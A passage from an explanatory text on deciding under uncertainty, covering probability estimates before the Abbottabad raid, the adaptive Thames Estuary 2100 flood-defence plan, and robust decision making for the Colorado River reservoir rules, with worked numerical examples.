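The spread of estimates was also useful because it prompted Obama to ask why the team leader and Morell were so far apart, and Morell told him about Iraq. Neither side of the dispute quite allows for this benefit. A single figure of 69 per cent would have hidden the disagreement, and words such as "likely" might have too. Friedman and Zeckhauser make a similar point in a later article, although in 2013 they wanted analysts to give the president just one estimate.

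### Whether to wait

A probability of 70 per cent can come from months of study or from a hunch. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the source shouldn't affect a choice that must be made now, but can affect whether to put off choosing. They recommend that analysts report how far an estimate might move as new information comes in, which they call its responsiveness.

They give three examples, all starting from a 70 per cent chance that bin Laden was there. The last two columns are calculated from the scores in the table of options, assuming that if he left during the month, the chance to act would be gone and the score would be 0.

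| What analysts expect within a month | Gain from waiting | Waiting pays if the chance of losing him is below |
|---|---|---|
| The estimate will be 60, 70 or 80 per cent, each equally likely | 0 | Never pays |
| 5% chance of ruling him out, 75% of moving to 80 per cent, 20% of moving to 50 | 1.5 | 2.5% |
| 15% chance of ruling him out, 35% of confirming he is there, 50% of no change | 4.5 | 7% |

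The whole gain comes from avoiding a raid on an empty compound. In the last row, for example, the gain is 15 per cent of 30, or 4.5. Confirming that bin Laden was there would add nothing, because at 70 per cent Obama would order the raid anyway.

In the autumn of 2010 the CIA still had ways to learn more, and Obama told it to use them. By April Panetta was saying that the agency had probably learned all it could in the near term. Waiting had also become riskier. McRaven wanted a dark night, and helicopters lift less in hot air, so if the team didn't go in the first half of May it might have to wait another four months, and the secret could easily leak in that time.

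In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast this with a decision in 2007. American analysts were virtually certain that a site in Syria, al-Kibar, was a military nuclear facility, yet President George W. Bush chose not to attack it. The reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, so there was little harm in continuing to watch. Bush also thought he couldn't justify a pre-emptive strike when the CIA had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. Evidence can be too weak to defend an attack in public even if the probability is high, and a break-even calculation omits this difficulty unless the scores include it.

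The same article reports an experiment in which 223 national security officials read about decisions such as a hostage rescue and rated their willingness to delay on a scale from 1 to 7. When analysts said that further work could change their estimate, the average was above 5 whether or not the analysts agreed. When further work was unlikely to change it, the average was 4.3 if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they didn't. Disagreement made officials more willing to delay even when they would probably learn little by waiting. Obama went ahead with the raid despite wide disagreement, when there was little more to learn.

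### What numbers do to officials

Critics often object that numerical estimates look more scientific than they are and so encourage people to take risks. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. Some read a plan with its chances described in words, and others read the same plan with percentages.

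In one plan, it was "likely" (65 per cent) that hostages were in a compound in Syria and "very likely" (80 per cent) that special forces could bring them out alive if they were. Among 199 officials who read only this plan, average support for the raid was 5.3 out of 7 when the chances were given in words and 4.5 when they were given in numbers. Support for waiting was 3.1 with words and 4.1 with numbers. The other 208 officials read three plans, and numbers made no significant difference to their support overall, although their support for this version of the hostage raid fell by about as much. One possible reason is that the raid's overall chance of success was only 52 per cent (65 per cent of 80 per cent), which is easy to miss when the chances are given as "likely" and "very likely".

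Numbers did cause a problem when the officials made estimates themselves. The 208 officials answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, using either percentages or a list of seven phrases. The researchers measured accuracy by the average squared difference between each probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Officials who used percentages did 14 per cent worse, mainly because they gave more extreme answers. The gap was 6 to 8 per cent when Friedman and colleagues interpreted the phrases differently, and there was no significant gap among the more accurate half of the officials. Training may help the rest. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, a study of 1,894 officials, Friedman (2025) found that two minutes of training significantly improved their judgements.

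So producing the numbers seems more dangerous than reading them. This is some evidence against the idea that percentages would have made Obama reckless. But the officials in the experiment saw one figure for each risk, whereas Obama heard several conflicting figures and complained of confusion.

### Tehran and the spare helicopters

In April 1980 American forces tried to rescue hostages held at the embassy in Tehran. Too many helicopters broke down, and the commander called off the mission at a landing site called Desert One. A helicopter then hit a transport plane, killing eight servicemen. Robert Gates, Obama's defence secretary, had been in the White House Situation Room that day. In the debate over the Abbottabad raid, he repeatedly told the others that something always goes wrong in a military operation. He also said that President Jimmy Carter had never recovered politically from the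 failure, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *2 ex-leaders reflect on bin Laden raid*.

The Tehran mission provided very little evidence of how often such raids fail, because it was a single case from thirty years earlier and McRaven had thousands of more recent missions to draw on. It was better evidence of how a raid could fail, since it showed that losing helicopters far from base could end a mission before the soldiers reached their target. Gates at first took this risk as a reason to use a drone, and supported the raid only in the last days. But planners could also prepare for the loss of helicopters.

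McRaven thought he might lose a helicopter, so he kept another nearby. *The point of the spear* (Bowden, 2012) describes three large Chinook helicopters following the two that carried the team. One Chinook stopped just inside the Afghan border, and the other two flew to a staging area north of Abbottabad.

McRaven had also considered what to do if Pakistani forces surrounded the compound. He thought the team might be able to negotiate its way out if it had bin Laden. Obama didn't want to depend on that and told McRaven to have the team ready to fight its way out, so McRaven had combat aircraft waiting across the border.

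Before take-off, McRaven had mostly decided what to do if the Pakistanis discovered the helicopters. If it happened at the border, a quarter of the way in or halfway, they would turn back. Between halfway and three quarters, the decision would depend on what was happening on the ground, and after three quarters they would keep going. In 1976, by contrast, nobody had answered Russell Alexander's question about what would make the swine flu programme change course.

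The plan also covered an empty compound. Panetta ordered the team to get bin Laden "and if he isn't in there, get the hell out". Obama made the raid a covert action so that the United States could deny it if the team found nobody and left unnoticed.

On the night of 1 May, one of the two helicopters went out of control above the compound and landed hard in an animal pen. Nobody aboard was seriously hurt. McRaven called in the backup, and the team carried on and killed bin Laden. It also killed a woman. The team collected so many documents that it stayed 48 minutes instead of the planned 30, and it blew up the damaged helicopter before leaving. No Americans died.

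If the house had been empty, the crash would have ruined the plan to deny the raid, because the wreckage was lying in a Pakistani city. An empty house and a crash together would have been worse than one would expect from the separate plans for each.

The raid's scores of 95 and −30 already allow for this. They assume a 1 in 4 chance of losing a helicopter and combine these outcomes:

| What happens on the raid | Bin Laden there | Bin Laden not there |
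|---|---|---|
| No helicopter lost | 100 | −20 |
| Helicopter lost, with a backup | 80 | −60 |
| Helicopter lost, no backup | −100 | −100 |

Without a backup, the raid would score 50 if bin Laden was there and −40 if he wasn't. It would then be better than the drone strike only if the chance that he was there was above 75 per cent, compared with 27 per cent with the backup. The higher threshold falls in the middle of the advisers' estimates, so the choice would have depended on which estimate was accepted. The drone strike would have been better at Morell's 60 per cent, Obama's 50 or the average of 69.

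The backup therefore changed the payoffs so that nearly all the estimates led to the same choice, although the probability that bin Laden was there still mattered. The size of the change depends on the risk of losing a helicopter. If that risk were 1 in 10, a raid without a backup would need only a 31 per cent chance that he was there, and the advisers' disagreement would hardly have mattered with or without a backup.

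McRaven has said that the probability made no difference to him as a commander, because his team would search the house the same way whoever was inside. But he knew it still mattered to the decision to order the raid. When he heard the red team's figure of 40 per cent at one of the last meetings, he thought the mission was off.

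## The Thames flood defence plan

In 1953 a storm surge from the North Sea flooded the Thames estuary and much of England's east coast. London's main protection against another surge, the Thames Barrier, began operating nearly thirty years later. It is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, and the Environment Agency raises them when it expects a dangerous tide. According to the engineering institution IET, the barrier's builders meant it to last until 2030, and the agency now expects it to protect London until 2070. Whatever replaces it will have to cope with the unknown sea levels of the 22nd century.

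The agency began to study the problem in 2002 and published its plan, Thames Estuary 2100, in 2012. The plan leaves the choice of replacement open and lists what to monitor in the meantime.

### Too wide a range to build for

Carbon Brief reports that in 2012 the Met Office's models projected that sea level around the estuary could rise by 20 to 90 centimetres this century. The Environment Agency based the dates in its plan on a rise of 90 centimetres but wanted a plan it could adapt to a rise of 2.7 metres, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016).

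Later research has not narrowed the range. The plan's ten-year review allowed for as much as 1.15 metres of sea level rise by 2100, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021). Xinhua's *Half million more people in Britain could face flooding risks this century* (2026) reports that a study led by the Met Office and the University of Bristol projected a rise of 0.4 to 0.6 metres around Britain by 2100, and that the sea could rise by more than 15 metres by 2300 if the ice sheets became unstable.

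A barrier designed for a sea-level rise of 90 centimetres would be too low if the sea rose by 2.7 metres, but most of the height of one designed for 2.7 metres might never be used. In its *TE2100 Plan* (2012), the Environment Agency considered building a large defence straight away. It decided that this would be expensive, would damage the environment and might leave London with a "white elephant" if the risk grew more slowly than predicted.

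The agency had plenty of measurements, but they came from the old climate, like the imaginary town's seventy years of river records. The agency therefore had to use climate models in place of data about the new climate.

### Several routes with a common start

Upstream of the barrier, walls and embankments hold back ordinary high tides, and the barrier keeps out storm tides. Downstream, the walls have to hold back both, so they are higher. If the agency raises the upstream walls, it can leave the barrier's gates open during higher tides, which gives it more time to maintain the gates.

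For the years after 2070, the agency considered four kinds of solution. It could improve the existing barrier and walls, let storm water spill onto four areas of marsh, build a new barrier further downstream, or build a barrier with locks so that boats could pass while the gates were shut. In its cost-benefit analysis, the two best options were improving the existing system and building a new barrier at Long Reach, near Dartford. The new barrier seemed slightly better economically, while improving the existing system seemed better for the environment. But the work needed before 2070 was the same for both, so the agency put off the choice until 2050.

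To keep several routes open, the Environment Agency suggested giving new defences foundations that could support higher ones, which costs more at first. It also wants to secure land for barriers that it may never build. Maps in its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, updated in December 2025, show areas of interest of 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach. Demand for land there is very high.

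The plan has ten indicators, including average sea level, the height of storm tides, the condition of the walls, how often the barrier closes, and public attitudes to flooding. The Environment Agency checks the indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. If an indicator changes significantly, the agency can bring work forward, delay it or switch to another route. It has to make some of these decisions at least 20 years before the new defences are due to start working.

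The agency calls the indicators "triggers for change", but describing a change as significant doesn't specify the value at which to act. Barrier closures come closest to a real trigger. Brand and Haigh put the limit at an average of 50 closures a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance.

### A map of possible switches

In 2013 the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues set out a general method for plans of this kind, dynamic adaptive policy pathways. It works roughly as follows:

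1. Planners describe the present system, decide what counts as success and list the main uncertainties.
2. They simulate the system year by year in many possible futures, as planners on the Colorado River also did, and look for the conditions in which it fails.
3. They list measures that could prevent those failures.
4. For each measure, they work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting the objectives. This is its adaptation tipping point.
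5. They draw a map of the measures and the possible switches between them, leaving out switches that make no sense.
6. They choose one or more preferred routes through the map. People with different values may prefer different routes but still agree on the first step.
7. They add contingency plans to keep the preferred routes usable, and choose indicators and triggers.
8. They write down what to do now and what to leave for later, carry out the first steps and watch the indicators.

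The table gives an invented map for a small estuary and counts every lifetime from today. A rise of 5 millimetres a year is about the average near Tower Bridge since 1993, according to the Zoological Society of London.

| Measure | Stops working after a rise of | Lifetime at 5 mm a year | Lifetime at 15 mm a year | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present walls | 0.3 m | 60 years | 20 years | Flood storage, higher walls, new barrier |
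| Flood storage | 0.5 m | 100 years | 33 years | Higher walls, new barrier |
| Higher walls | 0.9 m | 180 years | 60 years | New barrier |
| New barrier | 2.5 m | 500 years | 167 years | None |

The map looks like a metro map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, with stations where planners can switch to another measure. Four routes lead from the present walls to the new barrier. If developers build houses on the marshes, the two routes that use flood storage will no longer be possible.

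The tipping points are heights, so the speed of sea level rise affects when they are reached but not the heights themselves. The Environment Agency says that new climate projections may change the deadlines for raising the Thames walls but not the heights the walls must reach. People who disagree about the climate can therefore still agree on the map of alternatives. Britain's 2011 pandemic strategy, which planned only for flu, had no such alternatives to switch to.

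The Netherlands applies the approach nationwide in its Delta Programme, which covers flood safety and freshwater supply. Planners make the decisions that can't wait, leave others open and reconsider the main ones every six years. The programme has its own law, its own fund and a commissioner who reports to the government every year. The Thames plan has weaker backing. After the plan's ten-year review, its advisory group asked the environment secretary to give the plan legal force in local planning and long-term funding, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*.

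### What waiting is worth

Suppose a high sea wall costs 100 now. A low wall costs 60, and raising it later costs another 55. If *p* is the chance that the low wall will need raising, it costs 60 + 55*p* on average. This is less than 100 if *p* is below 40/55, or about 0.73.

Money spent later also counts for less today. At the 3.5 per cent annual discount rate that the British Treasury uses for most public projects, a cost twenty years away counts for about half, so the extension costs 27.5 in today's money. Even if the town is certain to need the extension, the low wall and extension together cost 87.5, so starting with the low wall is cheaper however likely the extension is.

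A Bayesian can fairly reply that this is an expected value calculation, and an old one. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that people who expect to learn more should be more reluctant to do something irreversible. Economists usually call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". With discounting and a *p* of 0.5, the low wall costs 73.75 on average, which saves 26.25. Paying later accounts for 12.5 of that. The other 13.75 comes from the chance of never having to pay, and the town gets it only if it can find out in time whether it needs the extension.

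The town can compare the walls even if nobody knows *p*. If it discounts future costs, the low wall is better whatever *p* is. If it doesn't, it could use minimax regret and would again choose the low wall, because the high wall would waste 40 if the sea rose slowly, while the low wall would cost 15 too much if it rose fast.

A pathway map adds a record of which later steps each first step leaves open, what to measure, and when to decide. An expected value calculation can include all of this, but someone has to list the steps first and assign probabilities to every rate of sea level rise and to what the town might learn along the way. The agency could do without those probabilities in 2012 because its leading options began with the same work.

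The case for the low wall depends on the cost of the extension. If the extension costs twice the estimate, the doubling cancels the effect of discounting and the break-even probability returns to 0.73. Errors of this size do happen. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that officials have told the Financial Times a new Thames barrier could cost at least £20 billion, more than double earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion.

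Builders also have to be able to raise the first wall later. Suppose that 5 of the 60 pays for strong foundations, and that without them a town needing a higher wall would have to pull the first one down and spend 100 on a new one. If *p* is the chance of needing a higher wall, then, ignoring discounting, a wall without strong foundations costs 55 + 100*p* on average, compared with 60 + 55*p* for a wall with them. The foundations are worth their cost if *p* is above 1 in 9.

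### Warnings and building times

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to build. Suppose a wall can cope with a rise of half a metre, and planning and building an extension takes 20 years. The table shows the year the extension would be ready and the year the old wall would become too low.

| Start work after a rise of | Sea rises 5 mm a year | Sea rises 10 mm a year | Sea rises 15 mm a year |
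|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 40 years early | 10 years early | Just in time |
| 0.3 m | 20 years early | Just in time | 7 years late |
| 0.4 m | Just in time | 10 years late | 13 years late |

A town that starts work once the sea has risen 0.2 metres is safe at all three speeds but may spend the money decades too soon. One that waits until 0.4 metres is relying on a slow rise. To choose between them, the council has to judge how likely a fast rise is, which it avoided doing when it chose the wall. It can reduce this problem by also tracking the speed of the rise and starting earlier if the rise accelerates.

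The indicator has to change early enough for people to notice. The walls are there to hold back storm surges, but surges are too rare to serve as a good warning. If the yearly chance of a certain surge doubled from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50, there would still be a 55 per cent chance of not seeing one in the next thirty years. With no change in the risk, that chance would be 74 per cent, so planners could learn very little from three decades without a surge. Average sea level is a much better signal because gauges measure it continuously. The agency treats it partly as a sign of how high future surges will reach.

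The barrier closes more often than great surges occur, but the closures are still hard to interpret. *Before the flood*, from e-mc2.gr, reports that the agency closed it four times in the 1980s, 35 times in the 1990s and about 75 times in each of the next two decades. Fifty of the 74 closures in the 2010s came in 2013–14. Carbon Brief attributes 38 of the first 43 that season to river flooding and five to the tide. Heavy rain was therefore the main reason for the 50 closures, so they provide little evidence about whether the sea is rising faster than expected.

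Averaging prevents one wet winter from setting off the trigger, but it also delays a genuine warning. If closures jumped from 7 a year to 60 and stayed there, a ten-year average would take nine years to pass 50.

The Financial Times reported that the agency expects 50 closures a year by 2035. The flat total for the 2000s and 2010s doesn't rule this out, because once the sea is high enough for ordinary high tides to threaten the upstream walls, a small further rise brings many more closures. Brand and Haigh describe a tool that simulates future closures, allowing for sea level, tidal cycles, storm surges and better forecasting. Planners can act on its results before closures increase, but they then depend on the model.

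### Deadlines that moved

The reviews changed the plan. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that in 2023 the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040. The agency also found that the costs and benefits of the options had moved closer together, so the two leading options no longer stood out. It now lists seven options, four of which have a very similar balance of costs and benefits. Whichever it picks, it expects to need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates by 2120.

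Part of the change came from misjudging how long planning would take, rather than how fast the sea would rise. The agency had allowed five years to plan higher walls downstream of the barrier and now allows 10 to 15. Those walls must be ready by 2040, so even without counting construction, planning has to begin by 2030 at the latest instead of 2035.

The existing barrier's history might have been a reason to allow more time for its replacement. London got a working barrier 29 years after the 1953 flood, while the 2012 plan allowed 20 years from decision to operation. However, one barrier is a very small reference class, and about half of those 29 years passed before officials chose a site.

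In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that senior officials at the agency had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, because the agency was closing it more often than expected. The Greenwich Wire (2026) adds that a new one could take as long as 30 years to build. If it does, the government would have needed to order a barrier for 2050 by 2020, and would need to order one for 2060 by 2030. If the government waits until 2040, the deadline the agency moved to in 2023, the new barrier may not be ready until 2070, at least ten years later than the officials think it might be needed.

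This is the clearest sign in the plan's history of a late warning, but it isn't yet proof. The report relies on what officials said in private, and 30 years is the upper end of their estimate of how long construction would take. Ivan Haigh, a University of Southampton researcher, contributed to the ten-year review and had earlier given a similar view of the barrier's life. He was "fairly confident" that it could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency stopped closing it for river floods, made better forecasts and eventually raised London's walls. If the agency kept closing it for river floods, he expected its life to end by 2030 or 2035.

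The agency plans a roadmap for choosing the replacement that could lead to a decision before 2040, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. After the Financial Times report, the agency's director for flood risk said that it was "actively assessing options", including upgrading or replacing the barrier.

A timely warning helps only if someone acts on it. The agency is responsible for only 12 per cent of the estuary's more than 3,000 defences, according to the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over the last decade* (2021). Councils and private owners have to raise many of the others. Rosanes reports that some people in the agency doubt whether the upstream work is feasible, because it involves so many landowners.

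No one has settled who will pay, either. The Environment Agency (2023) promised that by 2025 it would publish a strategy for closing the gap between government money and the plan's costs, including how to fund a new barrier. In August 2026 the agency was still "exploring options for funding", according to the Financial Times.

In the wall example, suppose again that the town has an even chance of needing the extension, and that failing to build it in time would lead to a flood costing 500 in today's money. The low wall saves 26.25 only if the town always acts on the trigger. If there is more than an 11 per cent chance that a future council will ignore the trigger, or notice it too late, the town should build the high wall now.

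## Planning water supply on the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to about 40 million people in seven American states and Mexico. Two large reservoirs store its water: Lake Powell, behind Glen Canyon Dam, and Lake Mead, downstream behind Hoover Dam. The rules for running them through dry years expired in 2026. To prepare new ones, the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that operates the dams, tested several plans against hundreds of possible futures without saying how likely any future was. The Bureau needed new rules by 1 October 2026, while London's planners could put off their largest choice for decades.

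### A record that misled its readers

In 1922 the seven states signed a compact that gave 7.5 million acre-feet (maf) of water a year to the Upper Basin (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and the same to the Lower Basin (Arizona, California and Nevada). An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot. According to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River's next 10 years*, the division assumed an average flow of 18 maf, based on measurements from unusually wet years. A later treaty promised Mexico another 1.5 maf, which brought the total allocation to 16.5 maf.

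The figures below, from the Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026), give the river's natural flow at Lees Ferry, just below Lake Powell. Natural flow is the amount of water that would pass if nobody upstream stored or used any.

| Period | Average flow per year |
|---|---|
| 1906–2024 | 14.6 maf |
| 1988–2024 | 13.0 maf |
| 2000–2024 | 12.4 maf |

If yearly flows have a standard deviation of 4 million acre-feet (maf), an average over twenty independent years would have a typical error of 4/√20, or 0.9 maf. An error of 3.4 maf would be extremely unlikely. Yet the twenty-year estimate of 18 maf is 3.4 maf above the average since 1906, partly because wet years come in runs. Twenty consecutive years therefore contain much less information about the average than twenty years drawn at random from several centuries.

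A longer record would have helped the negotiators of 1922, but it wouldn't have prepared anyone for the present drought. Tree rings give rough estimates of river flows from long before anyone measured them. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Purpose and Need* (2026) notes that 2000 to 2025 was drier than any 26-year period in a reconstruction that begins in the year 760. Warmer weather dries the soil and increases evaporation, so the same rain and snow now produce less river water.

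Planners used to simulate the river under a set of flow sequences and report the percentage in which a reservoir fell too low. That percentage depended on which sequences they used, and it was small if most of them resembled twentieth-century flows. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026) acknowledges that such projections did not convey the real risks and "contributed to insufficient protection against the ongoing drought". Planners had a formal probabilistic analysis for this decision, and it made people too confident.

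Climate models can't readily replace the old record because they differ on how much rain and snow will fall, although they all project a warmer basin, which reduces the flow. The basin lies between a northern region where most models project more rain and snow and a southern one where they project less, so a small shift in the boundary can greatly change the river's flow. Analysts then need further models to turn coarse climate projections into flows from particular mountains, and those models differ too. The bureau eventually used a set of flow sequences that included climate projections, with average flows from 2027 to 2060 ranging from about 8 to 20 maf. It has paid for research into better predictions since 2004, with limited success. Rebecca Smith, a bureau official quoted by Water Politics, said that scientists don't expect the range to narrow "anytime soon".

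### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, reverses the usual order of analysis. People normally try to agree on a forecast and then choose the best plan for it. Here they begin with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the uncertainties, the policy levers, the relationships and the measures of success. On the Colorado, the uncertainties include future flows and demand, and the levers include how much water to release from Lake Powell and how much to cut deliveries from Lake Mead. The relationships are the equations of a simulation model, which connects those choices to reservoir levels. One measure of success is whether Lake Powell stays high enough to generate power.
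2. Run each plan through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertainties.
3. Search the results statistically for the conditions that best separate failures from successes. This step is scenario discovery.
4. Change the plan to cope better with those conditions, often by adding a trigger for further action, and run it again.
5. Compare what each plan gives up to gain its protection. If none is acceptable, return to the beginning with new plans or different goals.

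The parties can put off arguing about probabilities until the last step, when they have a narrower question, such as whether a ten-year drought of a certain severity is likely enough to justify larger cuts.

To illustrate scenario discovery, suppose analysts run one plan through 100 futures, ten for each combination of average flow and growth in demand. For each combination, the table shows how many of the ten futures the plan fails in.

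| Average flow | Slow growth in demand | Fast growth in demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10–11 maf | 8 | 10 |
| 11–12 maf | 4 | 9 |
| 12–13 maf | 1 | 6 |
| 13–14 maf | 0 | 2 |
| 14–15 maf | 0 | 0 |

The plan fails in 40 futures, and the analysts want a short description of them. They could try "flow below 13 maf", which includes 60 futures, and the plan fails in 38 of those. The description's coverage is the share of all failures that it includes, here 38 out of 40. Its density is the share of its included futures in which the plan fails, here 38 out of 60.

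| Description | Futures included | Failures included | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 100 | 40 | 100% | 40% |
| Flow below 13 maf | 60 | 38 | 95% | 63% |
| Flow below 13 maf and fast growth | 30 | 25 | 63% | 83% |
| Flow below 12 maf and fast growth | 20 | 19 | 48% | 95% |

Narrower descriptions give fewer false alarms but miss more failures. A planner who wants warning of nearly every failure would choose "flow below 13 maf". One who has to justify an expensive pipeline might prefer the description in the last row, where failure is almost certain.

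With a dozen uncertainties, analysts can't find these descriptions by looking at a table, so they often use an algorithm called the patient rule induction method (PRIM). It starts with all the futures and repeatedly removes a thin slice, choosing the one that leaves the highest proportion of cases of interest among the futures that remain. The analysts then decide where in the sequence to stop.

The same example shows why a single risk percentage can mislead. Someone who trusted a wet record and ran only the 60 futures with flows of at least 12 maf would report a 15 per cent risk of failure, while someone who ran only the futures with flows below 13 maf would report 63 per cent. Both would still find that the plan is vulnerable when low flows coincide with fast growth. But coverage and density also change with the choice of futures, and critics argue that counting futures implicitly assigns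 them probabilities.

### The Basin Study of 2012

The bureau and the seven states began a study of the river's next fifty years in January 2010. RAND joined in January 2012, according to Coyote Gulch's *Rand, Justice, Infrastructure, and Environment* (2013). The study combined nearly 2,000 sequences of river flow with six projections of demand and two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate to produce more than 23,000 futures.

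RAND's analysts looked for the conditions under which the Upper Basin would send less water downstream than the compact requires, or Lake Mead would fall below 1,000 feet above sea level. For both failures, the best predictors were the long-run average flow and the average over the driest eight years.

| Failure | Long-run average flow | Driest eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Basin sends too little water | Below 13.8 maf | Below 11.2 maf |
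| Lake Mead falls below 1,000 feet | Below 15 maf | Below 13 maf |

The failure conditions for Lake Mead were hardly extreme, since the river's average flow since 1906 is below 15 million acre-feet (maf). If flows stay at their average since 2000, the river will meet the long-run condition for both failures.

The study then compared four portfolios of measures. One favoured dependable supplies and another favoured low environmental harm. A broad portfolio included every measure in either of these, and a narrow one included only the measures in both. In *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges*, Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) list conservation in cities and on farms and desalination of groundwater among the options that proved consistently effective. Desalinating seawater, managing watersheds and storing water underground were possible additions for futures that needed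 more investment.

RAND's analysts worked out good combinations of measures separately for each of many possible futures. A strategy could then start with the measures that appeared in most of the combinations and add others if conditions worsened. The Thames plan similarly starts with work that suits several later routes. But the Basin Study set no rules for the reservoirs, which continued to operate under 2007 guidelines.

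Those guidelines included a contingency plan that tied cuts in deliveries to the level of Lake Mead. The plan wasn't strong enough. The states agreed to further cuts in 2019, and from 2021 the government repeatedly took emergency measures to keep Lake Powell from falling too low. In spring 2026, after the smallest snowpack since records began in the 1930s, the government decided to send down up to 1 maf from an upstream reservoir and to release about 1.5 maf less from Lake Powell than scheduled.

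### Testing the rules for after 2026

The Bureau of Reclamation made this kind of analysis its main method for the new rules. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of the draft published in January, describes how the bureau combined 400 flow sequences with three starting reservoir levels to test each plan against 1,200 futures from 2027 to 2060.

The flow sequences came from five sources. Thirty-six were based on years since 1988, 64 came from climate models, and 100 were sequences in which the river's flow declines and becomes more variable. Another 50 rearranged the years of a severe drought between 1576 and 1600. The last 150 combined older climate projections with patterns of wet and dry years from tree rings. For the last two groups, an algorithm chose sequences that differed as much as possible from those already included, so that few kinds of drought went untested.

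The bureau measured a plan's robustness as the share of futures in which the plan met a set standard, an approach called satisficing. One such standard was that Lake Powell stay above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, Glen Canyon Dam can't generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that may not be reliable when used for long periods.

To find the failure conditions, the bureau used a simplified version of PRIM that considered one measure of flow at a time. It drew the line where about 90 per cent of the futures on the safe side were successes. In the small example, this rule would put the line at 13 maf, because 38 of the 40 futures above it succeed, whereas only 51 of the 60 above 12 maf do. A plan is no longer dependable below the line, but it may still succeed, as it does in 37 per cent of the example's futures below 13 maf.

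The Bureau of Reclamation concluded that, under a plan called Supply Driven, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet unless the future was wetter than the recent past. The threshold was a ten-year drought with an average river flow of 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The worst decade on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million.

The draft compared five plans. The cuts in the table include assumed reductions for Mexico.

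| Plan | What determines the yearly release from Lake Powell | Largest cut to the Lower Basin |
|---|---|---|
| No Action | Normally fixed at 8.23 maf | 0.6 maf |
| Basic Coordination | Level of Lake Powell | 1.48 maf |
| Supply Driven | 65% of the average flow over three years | 2.1 maf |
| Enhanced Coordination | Levels of both lakes, ten-year flow and deliveries | 3.0 maf |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | Upper Basin storage and recent flow | 4.0 maf |

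No plan could be best at keeping the reservoirs high, avoiding cuts and generating power all at once. According to the final analysis, published in July, even unprecedented cuts might not stabilise the reservoirs if flows averaged less than 10 maf.

### The decision and the bargaining

The government announced on 21 August 2026 that it had chosen none of the five plans. The Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026) instead sets limits for the ten years to 2036, and officials will normally write new rules within those limits every two years. They may cut deliveries to the Lower Basin by up to 3.0 maf a year and release between 5 and 12 maf from Lake Powell. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet or Lake Mead below 1,000 feet, they must consult on further action, but the framework does not specify what they must do after that.

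The first set of rules covers operating years 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 October 2026. It cuts the Lower Basin's water by 1.25 million acre-feet a year, according to Western Water's *The Decision*. Arizona loses 760,000 acre-feet of that, or about 27 per cent of its supply, according to ABC15's *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%* (2026). When the government made the decision, the two lakes together held 12.5 million acre-feet, roughly one year of the river's recent flow.

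The seven states had failed to agree on long-term rules despite years of talks and several meetings of their governors, but the analysis affected the options they discussed. The Bureau of Reclamation built a website where anyone could design a plan and test it in thousands of futures. By November 2025, its 791 registered users had created 356 plans. Their work helped shape the cuts and releases in Maximum Operational Flexibility, which began as a proposal from conservation groups. The bureau also simulated the rival proposals from the Upper and Lower Basins and, according to its *Description of Alternatives* (2026), found that each "lacked an appropriate basis" for running the two lakes together.

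In 2025 all seven states were considering the idea behind Supply Driven, which is to base Lake Powell's releases on the river's average flow over the previous three years. If the flow averaged 12.4 million acre-feet (maf), the lake would release about 8.1 maf, and if it averaged 10 maf, the release would be 6.5 maf. Such a rule needs no forecast, so states that disagree about the climate can still accept it. But the states didn't reach full agreement, and by 2026 the talks had moved to other ideas.

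The main dispute was over who should lose water. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin, while the Upper Basin states replied that poor snowfall already leaves their users short of water. Simulations can show how large the cuts must be to protect a reservoir, but a farmer in Colorado and a city in Arizona who accept that total may still disagree about their shares. For 2027 and 2028, the analysts took their assumptions about sharing the 1.25 million acre-feet from a Lower Basin proposal.

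The failure to agree also shortened the plan. In 2023 the government expected to adopt rules lasting about twenty years. It later chose a ten-year framework with two-year rules, partly because the river was so uncertain and partly to leave room for a later agreement. The framework is easy to adapt, but it gives farmers and cities little idea of how much water to expect after 2028.

### Objections and replies

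This kind of analysis takes a lot of work. The bureau ran six training webinars so that states, tribes and others could understand the results. For each of many subjects, such as fish or electricity, it also held three to six meetings with experts to decide what should count as success. The draft contains more than 100 analyses covering 17 subjects. The effort is easy to justify for a river that supplies 40 million people. A small town choosing a reservoir could do a reduced version on a spreadsheet, with fewer futures and a cruder model.

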